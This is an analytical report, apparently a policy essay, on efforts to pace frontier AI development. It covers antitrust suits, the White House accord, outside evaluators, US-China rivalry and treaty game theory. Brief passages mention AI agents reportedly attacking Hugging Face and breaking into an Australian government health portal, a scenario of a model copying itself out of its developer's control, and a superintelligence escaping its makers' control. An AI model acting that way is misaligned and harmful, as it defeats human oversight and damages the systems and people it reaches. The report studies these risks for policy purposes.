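On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying users of AI models sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). They hope to represent other subscribers too. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, that this coordination began with the July statement, and that it made subscriptions less valuable.

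The plaintiffs agree that AI development needs to slow down for safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They object to a private agreement between the companies, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

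The antitrust objection to a joint slowdown rests on the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal regardless of their effects. When a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts instead apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Holland & Knight think a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it. Companies would be in a stronger legal position if they funded safety research jointly but each set its own timetable.

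In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that arguments against competition itself should go to Congress. Even under antitrust law's rule of reason, courts mainly consider effects on competition, but much of the benefit of slowing AI development would go to people who never buy an AI subscription.

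The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Each company may lawfully decide to slow down by itself, even if it expects the others to do the same. Three executives praising a fourth's essay is not obviously an agreement, although a court might see it as part of one. So far the dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to private arbitration, which the users opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

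The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, offers companies some protection. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government of the venture, anyone who later sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. It could therefore protect a shared laboratory for testing models, but probably not a promise by each company to slow its own work.

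Companies that keep going also face legal risks. On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* says the groups rely on California's law against unfair competition. If the groups won, the court could order all five companies to stop without the companies having to agree among themselves.

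### An exemption, a government forum or separate steps

Congress could exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) revealed in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to attach an exemption to a defence bill. By early December, Congress had passed no new AI law.

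An antitrust exemption would let AI companies agree to slow down, but it would not make them join an agreement or keep to it. A broad exemption could also protect ordinary price collusion. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use the exemption to publish capable models for anyone to download and modify, once those models have passed independent risk tests. This would give smaller firms something in return, but nobody can recall a downloaded model if it later proves dangerous.

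Alternatively, the government could run the process itself. Officials would call the meetings, keep a record and approve any limits. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Government supervision would reduce the danger of a secret cartel, but the government would have to want a slowdown. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" in response to the September proposals.

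The remaining option is for each company to act separately. Altman said that OpenAI could start providing more assurance about safety without waiting for an exemption or a new law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law is enough or whether the competition agencies should give clearer guidance.

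Separate action works well for testing and outside evaluators, which a company can introduce whatever its rivals do, but less well for slowing down. A company that wants to slow down only if others do has to tell them so, and "we will if you will" begins to resemble the kind of agreement the Sherman Act prohibits. Companies could instead watch and respond to one another without negotiating, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they would need reliable public information about each other's pace, and they would have to accept that any of them could stop holding back at any time.

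A law or a government-run process therefore looks like a better way to actually limit speed than an exemption. A law could also bind a company that doesn't want to take part.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics see the campaign as a way to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Sacks objects that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and risk reports but small firms can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

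The leading companies also have to worry about competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

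A joint delay could be profitable in a simpler way. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and companies start it early in large part because of competition. If they all postponed it, each could put off the expense without losing customers to the others.

But that argument applies only to a joint delay, because a company that delays alone risks losing customers. Some of Amodei's proposals are also hard to explain as protection for Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

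Exempting small firms, as California does, would answer Sacks's objection, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Each exemption helps competition but also exempts another developer that might be careless. Limiting only the largest training runs would be a reasonable compromise, because it would mainly affect the leading companies.

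### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method.

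Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It could therefore help in the all-or-nothing game, by giving companies more confidence in one another, but not in the spillover game. Even that help is doubtful. The accord doesn't limit speed, and companies can interpret its four layers in their own ways, so rivals learn little from a company's signature about what it will do. The president's approval also doesn't exempt the companies' meetings from antitrust law.

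The accord may still prove useful as a draft. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

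Outside evaluation has made the most progress. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly question the removals.

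Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have not fully delivered the access they promised, though he still thinks the original commitment was excellent.

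### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Companies might find it easier to start by planning a joint response to disasters than by agreeing to slow down. In March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Mengesha argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies had concentrated on preventing disasters and had hardly planned what they would do together if prevention failed. Without such plans, they might have to hold their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

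He proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Each developer, cloud provider and government agency would then file an "if-then" plan listing what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority in charge would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

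If one laboratory planned to cut off a runaway model's computing power while its cloud provider planned to wait for a court order, the registry could expose the conflict in advance. Good plans might earn a company government contracts or access to public computing power, which Olson would call selective incentives. A company could also post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own conditions were met.

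The registry wouldn't require companies to agree on how likely a disaster is. A company that thinks a breakout very unlikely can still say what it would do if one happened. This is an advantage over pacing, which a company has little reason to accept if it thinks the danger is small. The registry also suits antitrust law better, because companies would give their plans to a public authority without having to negotiate with competitors.

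Preparation is a public good, however, so companies are tempted to free ride. Mengesha expects them to resist clear triggers because vague ones give them more freedom. An if-then plan can also make a race worse. He notes that Anthropic's policy proposals would let a developer lower its safeguards if another had already passed a dangerous threshold without them. If several companies adopted that rule, one careless competitor could release the rest from their promises.

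### Did anyone follow?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half the lead.

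The pause was partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, although dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to security and safety work. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

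A longer wait could slow companies much more. If a company produced a new model every 120 days and could not work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce its output from about 3 models a year to 2.7, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to about 2 or fewer. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models, so the effect would be smaller.

Rivals followed Anthropic when it promised to let in outside evaluators. OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and the other signatories of the White House accord accepted a weaker version within three weeks. Amodei thinks competition for staff helps such practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But a company can let evaluators in without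 falling behind, so its willingness to do so is a poor guide to whether it would give up a lead.

There is no sign that rivals matched the delay in training. On the day Amodei announced it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but their proposal did not include a delay of their own. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source from Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November.

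It is harder to say whether rivals exploited the pauses, but "ignored" is a better description. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. That is his own estimate, and rivals would presumably have kept working at the same speed anyway. Google's releases are not good evidence of exploitation either, because frontier models take months to build and Anthropic first disclosed the training delay on 26 October, in the documents for its stock market listing.

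But rivals had little chance to respond to the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and outsiders can't easily confirm when training starts. The listing documents make it likely that the delay was real, since a false statement to investors could bring legal penalties. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If it does, its rivals will have known about the delay for more than a month, and their own training schedules will be better evidence of whether they are willing to follow.

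## Does rivalry between states make AI development less careful?

Even if every American developer matched Anthropic's delay, companies in China could continue training. Within days of Amodei's first essay, President Trump insisted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this slogan to show how firmly Americans believe in a race with China. That belief could make AI development less careful through its effects on regulation, lobbying, secrecy or military use. It is hard to say how much it has done so, because governments and companies have many other reasons to hurry.

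### Regulation and lobbying

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. That July, his administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, and quotes the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, as rejecting "a globalist scheme of control".

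Much of this would probably have happened without China. The administration has cut regulation in many industries where no foreign rival is close behind. In November 2026, Trump said he was open to reasonable AI rules as long as they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Congress has not simply followed the China argument either. In 2025, the Senate refused to block state AI laws despite warnings that those laws would help China. Fear of China has probably influenced the president's decisions more than it has influenced Congress, which finds it hard to pass any AI law.

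China faces the same rivalry and has written more rules. Since August 2023, companies there have generally had to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. After a fatal crash in 2025, officials stopped carmakers from advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving and from testing new versions on customers' cars without approval. These restrictions slowed an industry in which Chinese companies compete directly with Tesla.

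A government can regulate AI while competing with other states, as China does. But China's rules do little to slow the most advanced research. Its chatbot rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and much of the required assessment concerns political content. Beijing has also held back on broader regulation. A comprehensive AI law was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Officials may have feared falling behind the United States, but they were also trying to revive a weak economy.

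American AI companies cite competition with China in their lobbying. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and his co-authors compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

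Rivalry with China doesn't explain why companies resist rules, since a company that wants free training data would want it even if China had no AI industry. But the rivalry may be why officials listen to them, because national security is a more persuasive argument than profit. Chinese companies seldom contest rules in public, so there is no comparable record of their lobbying.

### Secrecy and military use

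Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy and make joint safety research harder. Some signs of this appeared in 2025. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess rivals' systems, and Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States.

Yet Rendall and colleagues see far less secrecy in AI development than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, and Chinese and American researchers helped write a shared list of safety research priorities in Singapore in 2025. Trade secrets, which companies would protect even without a rival state, are probably a bigger obstacle to outside evaluators than rivalry between states. Fear of foreign spies can also make a company more careful, as when Anthropic delayed training a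 model partly to protect it from theft.

Rivalry matters most for armed forces, which would have much less reason to hurry without a capable opponent. In a strategy memorandum early in 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called for an "AI-first" force and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. On 30 September he announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army also wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on AI advice unless there are clear limits on which decisions people must make themselves.

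American forces may have come close to a serious mistake. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, repeats a CNN story that an AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. According to the story, the military was preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the intelligence more closely. China's army does not publish its own mistakes, and Chinese state television has an interest in reporting American ones.

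### Is there a race, and to what?

Countries can compete to use AI throughout their economies, to make their own chips, to arm their forces or to reach superintelligence first. Only the last closely resembles the models in which one winner takes everything.

Some Americans in government clearly want that prize. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Trump's remark in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" is harder to interpret, because his administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI.

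Chinese government plans are mostly about using AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance came almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States. Rendall and colleagues broadly agree, though they specify that they are judging China's public behaviour.

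Public statements are weak evidence. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. A government that was secretly rushing to build superintelligence would probably say the same. Some Chinese companies are also more ambitious than the official plans. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

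Spending is better evidence because it is costly. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025 alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Chinese buyers have also ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can get with a licence, because China is trying to build its own.

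A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything within a year or two would presumably buy every good chip it could. China's choice makes more sense if it expects a long industrial competition. But H200 orders don't include smuggled chips or the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chinese developers are nevertheless close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Many of the downloadable models in Mozilla's four-month estimate are Chinese. Some of this progress depends on American work. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. The lag therefore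 shows how quickly Chinese companies can follow American ones, and they might advance more slowly if nobody were ahead of them.

The evidence fits close commercial and military competition better than a Chinese government sprint to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if Beijing came to believe the American story of a race and decided that it had to race too.

### Spending a lead on caution

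Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because it could then "cash in" some of its lead to get safety right. Amodei argued similarly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. His September plan relies on the same idea, since companies in democratic countries can safely agree on limits among themselves only if they are ahead.

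How much time a lead can buy depends on the rival's speed as well as on the size of the lead. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at the leader's normal speed. Let v be the rival's speed and g the leader's reduced speed, both as fractions of that normal speed. If v is greater than g, the rival catches up after L/(v − g) months. By then the leader has gained L(1 − g)/(v − g) months for safety work compared with going at its normal speed. With a lead of seven months, the gains are as follows:

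| Rival's speed | Months gained if the leader stops | Months gained if the leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| 0.6 | 11.7 | 35 |

If a rival is moving at full speed, a seven-month lead gives the leader seven months for caution, however the leader uses it. If the rival is slower, the lead gives more time, especially if the leader slows down instead of stopping. A rival that has been copying the leader would also slow down when the leader did, so the lead would last longer.

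But a state with a lead won't necessarily use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Frudd reports that Bessent told CNBC in November that "we must stay ahead."

The seven-month lead also belongs to the United States as a whole. Other American companies are only a few months behind Anthropic, so it can't slow down by seven months unless the companies first solve their own collective action problem. And a leader that uses up its whole lead ends up level with its rival. Unless safety work is finished by then, the result is the kind of close race in which Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest precautions.

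The American lead in AI seems to have helped diplomacy. Bessent doubts that there would be any talks with China on AI if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, May 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

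### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government would enter the race because it expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. But a rival that expected the same would have a strong motive to stop the leader by sabotage or war before it finished. A system powerful enough to defeat another great power might also escape its makers' control, and if it didn't, the people who controlled it could threaten democracy at home.

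The belief that motivates states to race therefore also makes racing dangerous. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments that understood this would be in an assurance game, like states in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model.

This argument holds only if both governments take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and his co-authors, who make a similar case, admit that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Such policymakers would be less likely to start a war over AI, but also less likely to see any need for caution. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, but they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's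 advanced chips.

So far, the American pursuit of a lead has encouraged China to make its own chips but has not led to an attack. That supports the claim that racing makes a rival hurry, but it is little evidence about whether racing would lead to war, since neither country has yet come close to a decisive advantage.

### If the rival is less careful

A common objection to slowing AI development is that less careful developers would take the lead. This applies to China only if Chinese developers would keep going, overtake the Americans as a result, and be less careful once they were ahead.

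Nobody knows whether Chinese developers would keep going, because the United States has never offered to slow down if they slowed down too. A short American delay would be unlikely to put them in front. Anthropic's six-week postponement is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. A year's delay could put Chinese developers ahead, unless they slowed down as well.

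The evidence on care is mixed. In late 2025, METR found 12 companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's malicious instructions than agents built on American models. CAISI may be biased, as a US government body with a duty to promote American AI, but the gap is large.

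American systems caused the worst known incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and CCTV News reports that another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. Bessent was therefore wrong to say in November that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models. American companies may disclose more incidents, but they also run the most capable systems, which can do more damage when they go wrong. Slowing the leader reduces that danger now, and it makes things worse later only if a less careful developer takes the lead.

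### Export controls and China's objection

People on all sides of this argument can find reasons to support export controls or worry about them. If a lead is a buffer, controls make it last longer. In the table, if the leader slows to half speed, holding the rival to 0.8 of the leader's full speed raises the gain from seven months to almost twelve. If the main fear is a careless rival, controls limit how far it can advance while American companies slow down. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that tries to keep its rival permanently behind provokes the response it fears. Controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips, and once it does, the controls will have less effect.

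American policy has not consistently followed any of these lines of thought. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls, including by allowing H200 chips to be sold to China under certain conditions, and take this as a sign that it has not always behaved as if it were in a race. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The Straits Times reports that the new rules cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). American policy does not require developers to use the time they gain from the controls for safety work.

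China rejects the idea that other countries should secure a lead and then invite it to accept their terms. In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a fair relationship meant not seeking an absolute advantage for one side, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times article supplied by Chinese state media. Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. A state media commentary, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation.

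The objection has substance, although these statements also suit a country that wants fewer restrictions on its access to foreign technology. If both countries stop at the same time, whichever is ahead stays ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader lets the follower catch up first, but American officials are unlikely to do that for China, and Chinese officials have little reason to accept a freeze that keeps them in second place. Amodei's plan also leaves authoritarian governments until last, after companies in democratic countries would have set limits that China had no part in writing.

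The United States could offer China chips in return for keeping to an agreement. This would be a valuable selective incentive in Olson's sense, but China could use the chips to catch up if the agreement collapsed.

### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China have held official talks on AI since May 2024, when their representatives met in Geneva. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

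The United States and China agreed on two arrangements in Washington in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Stan quotes, announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for SI incidents. It also reports that both leaders agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the same two arrangements but refers to "AI" throughout. It also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

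Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. The American side is not ready for this. California's law normally gives developers 15 days to report, which is far too long to calm a crisis between two nuclear powers.

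The channel would mainly help keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A message alone would not be enough, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A government claiming an accident would have to share evidence, such as records of what the agents had done, some of which might be secret. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

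Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that, in prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced something narrower. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

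VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's wording also leaves its scope uncertain. A missile defence system that fires automatically would break a rule covering all military decisions, but perhaps not one covering only major actions. In the Chinese account in Global Times, which is more general and does not mention the military, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

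Neither government appears to have announced what information they exchanged about testing models, or whether the Dialogue held its own session. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and wanted moderate safety regulation, but he told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

No agreement between the two governments limits how fast either develops AI. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the military understanding in writing and define what counts as an incident without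 either side slowing its AI development.

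## What made earlier treaties on dangerous technologies work or fail?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, no court could make either of them comply. A state can complain to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the accused state to defend itself or accept a penalty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it is in that party's own interest. Governments have tried several times to make such treaties about dangerous technologies, and economists have a theory about when they should work.

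### The treaties that would help most attract few members

The theory comes from Scott Barrett, the economist who later ran the experiments on uncertain thresholds with Dannenberg. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that such treaties can do little when many states share a problem. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of his model with ten identical states, and simpler numbers give the same result.

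Each of ten states chooses an amount of restraint, q. Every unit benefits each state by 1, but providing q units places a burden of q²/2 on the state that provides them, so each extra unit adds more burden than the last. A state acting alone provides 1 unit, because the burden of providing more would exceed its own benefit. Treaty members choose what is best for them as a group. With k members, each unit benefits the group by k, so each member provides k units, while states outside the treaty still provide 1.

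| Members | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

All ten states would be far better off in a full treaty than with no treaty. But if nine had already joined, the tenth would get 50 by joining and 81.5 by staying out, because it would still benefit from the others' restraint. Even the fourth state would get only 14 by joining, compared with 15.5 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

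A small treaty holds together because the remaining members restrain themselves less when one leaves. A state that leaves a treaty with k members saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs and loses 2(k − 1) in benefits, so the saving is larger than the loss whenever k is above 3. Nobody would believe a threat by the other members to abandon the treaty completely, because if one of ten left, the remaining nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on and only 9.5 by giving up.

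The number of states that sign depends on the assumed costs and benefits, and ranges from none to all in the versions of the model that the FAO lists. But when many states share a problem, a large treaty forms only if cooperation would gain them little. A treaty with 150 signatories may just record what they would have done anyway. If only two states are involved, the theory predicts that both will sign and get the full benefit of cooperation, which is encouraging for AI if the United States and China are the only states that matter.

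### Changing the choice

Treaty designers can make staying out less attractive by having members stop trading with outsiders. Suppose each broken trading relationship lowers each state's payoff by 5. If nine of the ten states have joined, the tenth now gets 36.5 by staying out and 50 by joining. But if only five have joined, a sixth would get 4.5 by staying out and 2 by joining, because joining would end its trade with the four states still outside. A state does better by joining only once at least six others have joined.

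A minimum participation rule can get states past this point. If the treaty takes effect only when seven states have ratified it, a state gives up nothing by signing early, and in this example signing is never worse than refusing. The rule works like an assurance contract. Once the treaty is in effect, the trade restrictions discourage members from leaving.

Payments help bring states into a treaty when some would gain from it and others would lose. A poor state that would lose 4 by joining will join for any payment above 4, and richer members gain if its restraint is worth more to them than the payment. But each rich state would prefer that the others paid. Compensation therefore creates its own free-rider problem, as the FAO points out.

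### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit them. The original treaty froze each member's use of five CFCs at its 1986 level, then required use to fall to 20 per cent below that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent below it from July 1998 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990).

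The Protocol took effect only after at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year, and later had to ban imports of products that contained them. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it was making the same cuts. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to help these countries pay for alternatives. China and India, which had stayed out at first, joined over the next two years.

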